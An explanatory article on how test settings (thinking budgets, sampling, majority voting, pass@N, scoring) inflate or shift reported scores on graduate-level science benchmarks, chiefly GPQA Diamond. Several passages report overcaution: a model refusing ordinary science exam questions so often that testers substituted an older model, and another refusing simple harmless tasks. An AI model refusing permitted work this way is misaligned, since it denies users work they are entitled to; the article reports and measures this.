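# How test settings raise reported scores on graduate-level science benchmarks

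## The tests and the settings behind a score

Graduate-level science benchmarks are sets of exam questions in physics, chemistry, biology and related subjects that people usually need doctoral training in the relevant field to answer. AI developers use them to measure what their models know and how well they reason. A company releasing a new model typically publishes a table comparing the model's accuracy on these tests with that of its rivals. The headline score is the single figure the company reports for each test in that table or in the announcement.

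A reported score depends partly on the model and partly on elicitation, which is everything an evaluator does to get answers from the model: the prompt, the computation and tools provided, and how answers are sampled and combined. Developers mostly choose these settings themselves. Inflation is the amount by which a headline score exceeds the same model's score under the settings a reader would assume, or under the settings the developer used for rival models.

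### Writing and checking GPQA

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. According to the benchmark index labindex.pages.dev, they built it for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Such research needs questions whose answers specialists can confirm but clever non-specialists cannot simply look up.

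The team hired people who held or were working towards doctorates to write four-option questions in their own fields. A second expert in the field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the revised version. Then three skilled non-experts, who had similar training in other fields, tried it with full use of the web. They spent more than half an hour on a typical question. The experts who checked the questions answered 65% correctly and the non-experts 34%. Excluding clear mistakes that the experts recognised in hindsight raises their figure to 74%. From the New World's commentary *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* attributes many expert errors to the difficulty of the questions rather than to disputes over the answers.

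Blind guessing on four options scores 25% on average, or about 50 of 198 questions. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 34% means knowing only 12% of the answers, and 65% means knowing 53%. The formula is crude, since a test-taker who can rule out two options will guess right half the time, but it shows how little the non-experts gained from the web.

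GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions, chosen, according to insidejob.pages.dev's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), because both expert validators answered them correctly and most non-experts did not. Experts score 81.3% on this subset, and much of the rise from 65% follows from the selection rule. In a hypothetical pool where half the questions are clear and half are murky, an expert might answer 85% of the clear ones and 45% of the murky ones correctly, for an average of 65%. Two experts would both succeed on 72% of the clear questions and 20% of the murky ones, so clear questions would make up 78% of those that pass the filter. A new expert would average 76% on the remaining questions because the filter removed many murky ones. The two validators would average 100% because only questions they both answered correctly were kept.

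The published 81.3% is below 100%, so some questions must have got in even though a validator answered them wrong. The team probably counted an expert as agreeing if they first answered wrong but then accepted the writer's explanation. The filter also caps the non-experts' average on Diamond at one third, regardless of their skill, because each question had three non-experts and at most one could be right.

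People also cite a different expert score, 69.7%, and sometimes attribute it to the GPQA paper. It more likely comes from OpenAI. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the company recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for the launch of its o1 model. Those experts had no part in selecting the questions, so they are the fairer comparison for a model.

### Other tests in use

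Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions across many academic subjects. Some are multiple choice, but most ask for a short exact answer, so guessing adds very little to a score. SuperGPQA, from 2025, has about 26,500 multiple-choice questions across 285 graduate disciplines. Each has up to ten options, so random guessing scores close to 10%.

Several newer tests move away from the exam format. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes classic benchmarks as text-only questions that are quick to do, easy to grade and better answered by human experts than by machines, and suggests relaxing one of these conditions at a time. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 relaxes the condition that tasks be quick by giving the model a scientific research task that takes many steps on a computer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, treats it as one of its two main science evaluations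 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The other is the hard subset of CritPt v2, which covers physics reasoning. Artificial Analysis also runs HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge.

### One question through the pipeline

The *GPQA* documentation in Inspect Evals, a public library of test code from the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, includes a sample question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must choose the energy difference that would let an observer tell the states apart clearly: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ electronvolts (eV).

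A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, with a spread of roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the state's lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s divided by 10⁻⁹ s, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV, and the spread for the longer-lived state is a tenth of that. Only 10⁻⁴ eV is larger than the spread. Even if a model gets this physics right, several steps remain before its answer counts.

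The harness, the software that sends the questions, collects the replies and marks them, first inserts each question into a template. In the sample, the template requires the entire reply to be the word "ANSWER" and a letter, so the reply cannot include any working. Inspect Evals also has a setting, on by default, for chain-of-thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written out before the answer. The evaluator chooses the wording, whether to ask for reasoning, and whether to show solved examples first. The harness in EvalScope's *GPQA Diamond*, for instance, supports either zero or five examples. A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, may also precede the question. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many of these tests itself, leaves the system prompt empty.

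The order of the answer options is another setting. The configuration file in Hugging Face's *GPQA* lists three incorrect answers and then the correct one for every question. Without shuffling, a model that always chose D would score 100%, so the file turns shuffling on. In the sample question, the correct answer, 10⁻⁴ eV, is now first, so the right letter is A. An evaluator can shuffle once and keep that order for every model, or reshuffle on each repeat.

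The model then generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random from candidates with different probabilities. Temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. At higher values it picks less likely tokens more often, so two replies to the same question can give different answer letters. Epoch AI uses the developer's default temperature. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* specifies 0.6, with no fixed seed (a number that makes the random choices repeatable).

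The evaluator also chooses how long the model may think. A thinking budget caps the number of tokens the model can generate while reasoning about a question. Reasoning effort, a developer's named setting such as low or high, controls this less directly. Inspect Evals' own results from December 2025 suggest that thinking time can make a large difference to scores. GPT-5.1 finished all 198 questions in about two minutes and scored 65.2%, while Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%. The models and servers differed, so the times are only a hint, but two minutes leaves little time for reasoning, and a reader could easily mistake 65.2% for the best GPT-5.1 could do. The evaluator also decides whether to allow tools such as web search or a calculator.

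Suppose the model reasons correctly and ends its reply with "ANSWER: A". The scorer, which may be a rule, a program or a second model, has to find that letter and compare it with the answer key. If the reply ended with "so the difference must be 10⁻⁴ eV" instead, a strict scorer would find no letter and give no credit, but a second model would probably accept the answer. Epoch AI's strict scorer explains how Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, ten points below random guessing. The key can also be wrong for a small share of questions.

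Models sometimes refuse to answer a question. This used to be a minor problem, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026 with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, refused so often that the testing company Vals AI needed a workaround. Its *Claude Fable 5* explains that the company passed each refused question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This gave a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a difference of about 74 questions. Neither score is wrong, but the higher one is the combined result of two models.

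Finally, the harness averages the marks. On a test of 198 questions, each question is worth half a percentage point, and a model may answer the same question differently each time, so most testers run the test more than once. Inspect Evals and the Hugging Face file specify four runs, Liquid AI five (990 replies in all) and Epoch AI usually 16. The share of correct answers across all runs is called single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1. Repeating the test reduces run-to-run noise, which is the change in score when the same model retakes the test under the same settings. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and for GPT-5.1's single pass it was 3.4 points.

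An evaluator who collects several replies per question doesn't have to average their scores. For example, the model might answer the energy question four times and give A, A, C and A.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Credit for A, A, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) | Averages the marks of all the tries | 0.75 |
| Majority vote (maj@N or cons@N) | Submits the most common answer | 1 |
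| Best-of-N by scoring model | Submits the reply that a second model, without the key, rates highest | 1 or 0, depending on its pick |
| pass@N | Counts the question as solved if any reply is correct, which requires the key | 1 |

When OpenAI launched o1, it published both single-attempt scores and scores from a majority vote over 64 samples. On GPQA Diamond, its older model GPT-4o scored 50.6% with a single attempt and 56.1% with the majority vote.

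### Where scores stand in late 2026

When GPQA came out, the best result its authors got from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was 39%. By the guessing formula above, that is equivalent to knowing about a fifth of the answers. In 2026 the top models miss fewer than a dozen or so of the 198 Diamond questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September, has these figures:

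| Model | Developer | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 94.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 93.7% |

The highest and lowest scores in the table differ by less than five questions. OpenAI says its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", so the table doesn't show which effort setting produced a given score.

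Anthropic has since announced newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), and OpenAI did the same later that month in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But GPQA is becoming less useful for telling leading models apart. Vals AI considers the test saturated and no longer runs it on new releases, so its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) page is now an archive. Its last ranking, from 1 September, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol a quarter of a point behind. Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon omits GPQA and lists RiemannBench and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 under science and mathematics.

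Top scores on the newer tests are further below 100%, and evaluators' choices still appear to affect them. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 52.6%, while Google DeepMind's table, which uses Artificial Analysis' results for this test, lists it at 43.3%. The two tables give similar scores for GPT-6 Astra, 64.6% and 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra therefore leads Claude by 12 points in OpenAI's table and by 20 in Google DeepMind's.

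## Three views of what a headline score should measure

A researcher may want a science score to show which of two models is better. A government may want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and a company may want to know how often the answers it pays for will be right. Each would run the test differently, and no standard requires developers to use a particular method. In 2026, the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance.

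### Identical conditions for every model

Independent testers mostly want a difference in score to reflect a difference between models. Epoch AI argues that scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare because there are so many choices in how to set up the test and connect to the model. It looked at four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found four different set-ups, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. If one company reports 94% and another 92%, a reader can't tell whether the gap comes from the models or from the test software. Using the same harness for every model removes most of that doubt.

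Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) took this approach in *GIM*, a test of 820 reasoning problems from Meta. They standardised the prompts so that the score would depend on the model's reasoning and not on someone's skill at writing prompts, and they gave each model each problem five times. A fixed set-up also removes the temptation to adjust it until the score on that particular test goes up. Epoch AI calls this "hill-climbing" and warns that it is a risk of customising the harness for each model.

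It is hard to decide which test settings count as identical. A cap of 30,000 thinking tokens may cut off a model that reasons at length but never affect one that reasons briefly, and two developers' "high" settings may produce different amounts of thinking. Patel and colleagues ran 11 models at several thinking levels. In several model families, the score gap between the lowest and highest levels was at least as large as the gap between neighbouring leading families. The researchers call a single result per model "increasingly misleading", and their leaderboard lists many models more than once.

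Evaluators have more reason to hold marking fixed than any other part of the test, although identical marking can also mislead, as when Epoch AI's strict scorer put Yi-34B-Chat below random guessing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, recommends the same marking criteria for every model in all cases. It allows more variation in how models produce their answers. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one, so how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

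### The most a model can do

People who test models for dangerous abilities have the clearest reason to want the highest score a model can reach. If they underestimate its ability in weapons-related biology, the developer may release it without adequate safeguards, whereas an overestimate usually leads to some unnecessary caution.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". The methods it lists include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several replies, and having copies of a model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would. That range includes gains from tools and multi-step agent software, which a plain run of GPQA doesn't allow, so it is a poor guide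 to the gain on a multiple-choice exam.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do after some improvement instead of taking it exactly as it comes:

- Someone may steal the model, or download it if it is open, and then retrain it.
- Once a developer releases a model widely, many users will try many ways of getting more out of it, and nobody can predict how well the best of them will work.
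- A developer might have adjusted the model to fail the specific test while keeping the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to get away with.

METR's method separates "spurious" failures, which have an easy fix that would work on almost any task, from "real" failures, which have no obvious fix. Refusals on ethical grounds and replies in the wrong format are spurious, while faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept is real. The evaluator fixes the spurious failures or counts those runs as successes, so that only real failures lower the score. By this reasoning, Claude Fable 5's low GPQA Diamond score with refusals marked wrong is a poor measure of how much science it knows. METR had not tested the categories experimentally and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

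European policy has adopted much of this view. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the EU's code for AI developers as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Under the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies that sign must use state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate models for large-scale risks, and must minimise the chance of underestimating what a model can do. Their elicitation must be at least as skilled as that of people who might misuse the model. It must also match how they expect customers to use the model, including the tools it will have, which is closer to the third view below. These requirements do not apply to the exam scores in launch announcements.

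Some developers already combine many answers in their risk tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that one developer used a majority vote over 32 answers for multiple-choice questions on biological risk, and pass@12 for cybersecurity tasks. Pass@12 makes sense for hacking because an attacker needs only one success in twelve attempts and can see whether a break-in worked, whereas someone with a hard chemistry question usually can't check which of twelve answers is right.

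Some of this argument carries over to an ordinary science exam. Running out of tokens halfway through a derivation doesn't show that a model doesn't know the physics. The non-experts who took GPQA also had generous conditions, with web access and plenty of time. OpenAI's practice of reporting the maximum score at any effort level fits this view.

But "the most a model can do" has no natural limit, because an evaluator can nearly always allow more thinking or take more samples. In a risk test, the resources of a plausible attacker set a limit, but nobody has agreed on a similar one for launch tables. The developer's incentives also differ. A developer may gain from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so a rule that raises scores counteracts its bias. The same rule adds to the bias in a launch table, where the developer gains from a high score.

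### What a user gets from one answer

Most users ask a question once, on whatever setting the product gives them, and don't know the right answer. Single-attempt accuracy at that setting estimates their chance of getting a correct reply. It doesn't measure whether the model would be right again if they repeated the question or worded it slightly differently.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for measuring reliability separately. Suppose two models each score 70%, but one always fails the same 30% of questions and the other fails a different 30% each time. A company can learn which topics the first model handles badly and send those to a person, but it can't do this with the second. The Princeton researchers studied 14 models working as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and found that reliability improved only marginally between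 early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily. They also argue that 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks the work but inadequate when nobody does. They call the findings preliminary, and the study covered only a few benchmarks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on single questions. The questions are easy for people and not graduate-level. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. People working without tools got 91% of the originals right and usually needed about a minute, although the team had already dropped any original that fewer than three out of four people solved.

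Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has a single-attempt score of 83% on it, but only a 5 in 15 chance, or 33%, of getting all four tries right. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions.

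| Model and effort setting | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 90.9% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if they got it right on all 16 tries. Much of this drop is expected, because each extra try is another chance to fail. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right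 only some of the time.

These percentages don't transfer to GPQA. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had answered wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A user who asks one question still has the 97% chance, since the 86% applies to someone who relies on the model repeatedly. But the table shows that a small difference on one try can accompany a large difference in consistency. Moving GPT-6.2 Astra from low to extra high effort added 3 points to its single-try score and 18 to its consistency score.

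That is also awkward for people who hold the third view, because they have to say which user they mean. A subscriber on a fast default setting and an engineer paying for maximum effort get different products under the same name. People who hold this view also have to decide what to do about refusals. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because they think a model shouldn't refuse simple, harmless tasks, and this lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points. METR would repair the same refusals or count them as successes. An evaluator who mainly wants a fair comparison could accept either rule, as long as it applied to every model.

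### One invented model under three settings

Take an imaginary model that gets these scores on GPQA Diamond:

| Setting | Thinking | Answers per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product's default | Short | One | 78% |
| An independent tester's harness | Longer, with one cap for all models | One | 84% |
| The developer's best set-up | Maximum | Majority vote over 64 | 92% |

The developer then tries twenty prompts on the same 198 questions, keeps the one that scores highest, and announces 94%. On new questions of the same difficulty, that prompt scores no higher than the old one. In the announcement, the developer compares the 94% with a rival's 86%, which the rival got in the independent tester's harness.

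Readers who want models compared under identical conditions would use the independent tester's 84% and call the other 10 points of the announced 94% inflation. The announcement shows the model eight points ahead of its rival, but in the shared harness it is two points behind. Readers who want to know the most the model can do would use 92%. By that standard, the announced score is only two points too high, and the independent tester's is eight points too low. Readers who care about a single ordinary answer would use 78%, which makes the announced score 16 points too high and the independent tester's six points too high.

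That last person would also want to know how consistent the answers behind the 78% are. Suppose the model always gets 60% of the questions right, gets another 30% right three times in five, and always gets the remaining 10% wrong. Its single-attempt accuracy is 60% + (0.6 × 30%) = 78%. The chance of answering a question in the middle group correctly four times in a row is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the model is right all four times on only 64% of the test. A majority vote over many answers would get nearly all of the middle group right, so the same model would score close to 90%.

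### When strong elicitation becomes inflation

The 92% in this example is a legitimate result, and it would mislead nobody if the developer labeled it "maximum effort, majority vote over 64" and tested the rival the same way. Anthropic once published a GPQA result that used 256 samples per question, and disclosed this. The score is inflated when the developer omits the label, or when its own model gets 64 answers and the rival gets one. A footnote fixes the first problem but only partly fixes the second, because readers still can't tell what the rival would have scored with 64 answers.

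Tuning on the test questions is a separate fault, and disclosing it doesn't fix it. The International Network lists it among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guide suggests looking closely at two to five questions, using 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and keeping 20–30% unseen for the reported score. This is hard to do on GPQA Diamond because it has only 198 questions. Holding out a quarter leaves about 50, and at a true accuracy of 90% the standard error on 50 questions is 4.2 points, twice that of the full set. Tuning on GPQA questions outside Diamond would avoid the problem, although experts agreed less often on those.

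Reporting the best of several settings can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a model's true accuracy is the same at five effort levels, and run-to-run noise moves each measured score by about one point. The highest of the five scores will on average be 1.2 points above the true accuracy, even if no one intends it. The evaluator can reduce this error by averaging many runs at each level, which shrinks the noise, or by first choosing the level on a separate set of questions.

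The International Network's guide also distinguishes elicitation from the search for a maximum. An evaluator measuring a model's performance in typical use still has to elicit it properly, with the prompts and tools that its users would have. Strong elicitation is therefore compatible with all three views, as long as the evaluator states the purpose and records the settings tried and discarded.

### What evidence can settle

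Experiments can show how much it matters whether a launch table serves researchers, regulators or customers, though they can't decide which it should serve. The three views would rarely conflict if they led to nearly the same score. The gap between their scores depends on how much a model gains when an evaluator combines many answers, and how much it gains from more computation before the benefit levels off. Prompt wording and answer order may still change scores, or may no longer matter for models that reason at length. Evaluators can compare strict and lenient marking on the same replies. Outsiders can also rerun published tests, and Epoch AI reports that developers' GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs.

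## Should many answers combined into one count as the model's score?

If a tester collects 64 answers from a model to every question on an exam, the same answers can produce a score of 62% or nearly 100%, depending on the rule for turning them into one mark per question. People who think a score should reflect one ordinary answer object to most of these rules. Those who want to know the most a model can do accept some of them, but still have to decide whether a rule may use the answer key.

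### Four rules for the same answers

Average accuracy, or pass@1, is the plainest rule. Drawing more answers makes the result steadier but doesn't push it up.

Researchers also call a majority vote self-consistency. Despite the name "majority", the answer with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half of them. On a four-option test, 30% can be enough.

The result of best-of-N by scoring model depends on how well the scoring model distinguishes correct replies from wrong ones. If the first model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, two replies will both be correct 4% of the time, and exactly one will be correct 32% of the time. If the scoring model picks the correct reply over the wrong one 70% of the time, the submitted reply will be correct 4% + (0.7 × 32%) = 26% of the time. A scoring model that chose at random would leave the score at 20%, and one that tended to pick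 confident but wrong replies over correct ones would lower it.

Pass@N gives credit if any reply is correct, so the evaluator needs the key to pick the winner. The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to draw five answers and look for a correct one, but this gives each question only a 1 or a 0, so the result is noisy. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, explains the usual remedy, which Chen and colleagues introduced in their 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. The evaluator draws n answers, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes for each question:

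pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here k is the N in pass@N, and C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the measured 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 67%. This second method gives results that are too low on average, because underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula requires the answers to be independent draws from the model and n to be reasonably large relative to k. The Codex team drew 200 answers to estimate values of k up to 100.

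### Ten questions, four scores

A hypothetical test has ten four-option questions. On five of them, the model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly each time. On three, it has a 0.45 chance of choosing the correct option and chances of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1 of choosing the wrong ones, so the correct option is its most likely answer. On the last two, it has a 0.2 chance of choosing the correct option and a 0.6 chance of choosing one particular wrong option. Its average accuracy is (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.2)/10, or 62.5%.

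| Answers per question | Average accuracy | Majority vote | pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 67% | 85% |
| 64 | 62.5% | 79% | almost 100% |
| No limit | 62.5% | 80% | 100% |

With enough votes, the model gets full marks on the first eight questions and nothing on the last two. Most of the gain comes from the three middle questions. A user who asks one of these once will get a wrong answer more than half the time. With voting, the model still gets full credit, because the wrong answers are split between three options and the right answer is the most common one.

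Whether a vote over many answers should count as the model's score depends on what the score is for. If a model favors one answer over another by 45% to 25%, that preference carries real information about the physics or chemistry, and anyone willing to ask 64 times can find it without the answer key. Voting doesn't help a random guesser, whose expected score stays at 25% however many votes it casts. But most users don't combine many answers to a question, so the voted score measures a different procedure from the one they follow.

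Voting lowers the score on the last two questions. A single answer would be right a fifth of the time, but a vote among 64 answers is almost never right. Pass@64 would almost certainly count both questions as solved, since the chance that all 64 answers are wrong is 0.8⁶⁴, less than one in a million. Using a scoring model could give a score anywhere between these extremes, depending on how well it identifies the roughly 13 correct answers among the 64 for each question.

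How much voting helps also depends on the test's format. It should help more on open-ended questions, such as those that ask for a number, than on multiple-choice ones, as long as the model's wrong answers vary. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that a correct answer given only 20% of the time wins the vote if the wrong answers all differ from one another. This can't happen on a four-option question, because when one option gets 20% of the votes, at least one of the other three must get more.

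### When more votes lower the score

For a fixed question, extra votes favour whichever answer the model is already most likely to give. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) works out what this does to a whole test in the simplest case, where each answer is just right or wrong and more than half must be right. Models with identical single-attempt accuracy can respond to voting in completely different ways. Take three models that each score 75% on one try:

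- The first has a 75% chance on every question, so its score under voting climbs towards 100%.
- The second always gets three quarters of the questions right and the rest wrong, and voting changes nothing.
- The third always gets 54.5% of the questions right and has a 45% chance on the others. Its score falls towards 54.5%.

Voting can therefore change which model scores higher. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports an observed case on two-way decisions where a model with lower single-call accuracy overtook another after voting. The overtaken model may just have had less randomness in its answers for the vote to average out, so it was not necessarily worse for someone who asks each question once.

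A score can also rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose half the questions have a 0.9 chance of a right answer and half have 0.45, again with only two possible outcomes. The score is 67.5% with one vote, 69.9% with five and 68.9% with nine, and it approaches 50% as the number of votes grows. Accuracy on the easy questions reaches nearly 100% within a few votes, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling slowly. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derived the conditions for this pattern. An evaluator who plotted the curve and reported its peak would be choosing the number of votes after seeing the results.

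*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew at least 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting over 64 answers lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but the overall score still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

The two findings are consistent because the losses and gains differ in size. A question that the model gets right 15% of the time can lose only 15 points, while one where the correct option is the most common answer at 35% can gain 65. In Bahuguna's data the worst loss was 47 points, on a question where Qwen must have been right almost half the time but chose one wrong option slightly more often. The largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. A few large gains made up for many small losses, and readers could not have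 seen either from the published total.

The level of agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to which questions to vote on. When at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, hardly better than guessing. Bahuguna tested a rule that stopped after eight answers if they mostly agreed and otherwise took all 64. It saved computation but left accuracy almost unchanged. GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to be plausible, which may help explain why a weak model often picks the same wrong option repeatedly.

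These are small models that don't reason at length, and Llama scores close to chance on this test, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a leading model. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models but couldn't get usable results from hosted services on a small budget. Some evidence suggests that stronger models also repeat their mistakes. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues on financial questions, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about nine times in ten. About 60% of their errors recurred in at least 80% of reworded versions of the question. Voting can't correct such errors, because it helps only when the model's answers vary and the right one is still the most common.

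In a second measurement, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to make yes-or-no judgements about work by coding agents. On the one-fifth of items that the model usually got wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. Only the drop from one vote to five is informative. The final zero was guaranteed because the researchers sorted the items using the same nine votes, and an item that is wrong in most of nine votes must be wrong in the nine-vote majority.

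### What 64 votes did for o1

OpenAI's launch table for o1 gives scores by subject for a single attempt and for a vote among 64 answers. Overall, voting raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points but the full o1 model's by less than one, from 77.3% to 78.0%. With voting, o1's physics score rose from 92.8% to 94.2% and its chemistry score from 64.7% to 65.6%, but its biology score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%.

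One vote score in that table appears to be wrong. OpenAI lists o1-preview, the early version it released first, at 73.3% on one attempt and 78.3% by vote, which would put it just ahead of the full o1. Diamond has 19 biology, 93 chemistry and 86 physics questions, so the totals can be checked against the subject scores. For o1-preview, the subject scores by vote correspond to 14, 56 and 77 correct answers, or 147 out of 198. That is 74.2%, four points below the listed total. For o1, they correspond to 155 out of 198, which is 78.3%. The single-attempt totals all match their subject scores, and so does GPT-4o's vote total. Most likely someone put o1's total in o1-preview's column. If so, voting added only about one point to either reasoning model, not the five points the table shows for o1-preview.

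A small gain from voting is plausible for models that think at length, because they can try several approaches within one reply and drop the ones that fail. This partly achieves what a vote would across separate replies. The gain was larger in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American secondary-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one answer and 83% with a vote over 64. It reached 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers, but that changed both the selection method and the number of answers, so it doesn't show how much better the scoring function was than a vote. The vote's larger effect on AIME fits the point about scattered wrong answers, since AIME answers are whole numbers and a mistaken calculation can end in any of a thousand of them.

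### Why pass@N says little on a four-option test

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran nine models five times each on GPQA Diamond. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between scoring rules still holds. The researchers' "best-of-5" assumes a perfect checker that picks a correct answer whenever there is one. That makes it the same as pass@5, and different from choosing answers with a scoring model that can make mistakes.

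| Model | Average of five runs | Best of five with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.9% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| o1 | 76.7% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.8% | 90.9% |
| Random guessing (calculated) | 25.0% | 76.3% |

The last row, which isn't from Microsoft, shows the expected score for random guessing with five tries per question. A guesser misses a four-option question with probability 0.75 and misses it five times in a row with probability 0.75⁵, or 23.7%, so it gets at least one try right 76.3% of the time. That is higher than the scores of GPT-4o and the three other models in the table that don't reason at length. The margins are small, and a real guesser's score on 198 questions would vary by about three points, so it would be safer to call it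 a tie. But a measure on which GPT-4o ties with random guessing isn't measuring knowledge of science.

GPT-4o does badly by this rule because it tends to repeat its answers. If it had an independent 48.1% chance of being right on every attempt, it would get at least one of five right 96% of the time, but it was wrong all five times on 51 questions. A random guesser doesn't keep choosing the same wrong option, which raises its pass@N score. With 64 guesses, its chance of missing any given question would be about one in 100 million. Even on SuperGPQA, which has up to ten options per question, five guesses would score about 41% and 64 guesses 99.9%.

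This also weakens one of Balachandran and colleagues' conclusions. The best average score, o3-mini's 77.7%, was only 3.5 points above GPT-4o's best-of-five score. They concluded that the best reasoning model was only slightly more accurate than a hypothetical model trained to pick the best of GPT-4o's answers. By the same reasoning, o3-mini was only 1.4 points better than a hypothetical model trained to pick the best of five random guesses. A perfect checker for a multiple-choice question has to know the answer, so all the scientific knowledge would come from the checker. Their comparison works better on 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle where guessing is useless. GPT-4o's best-of-five score there was only 35.1%, against o3-mini's average of 96.1%.

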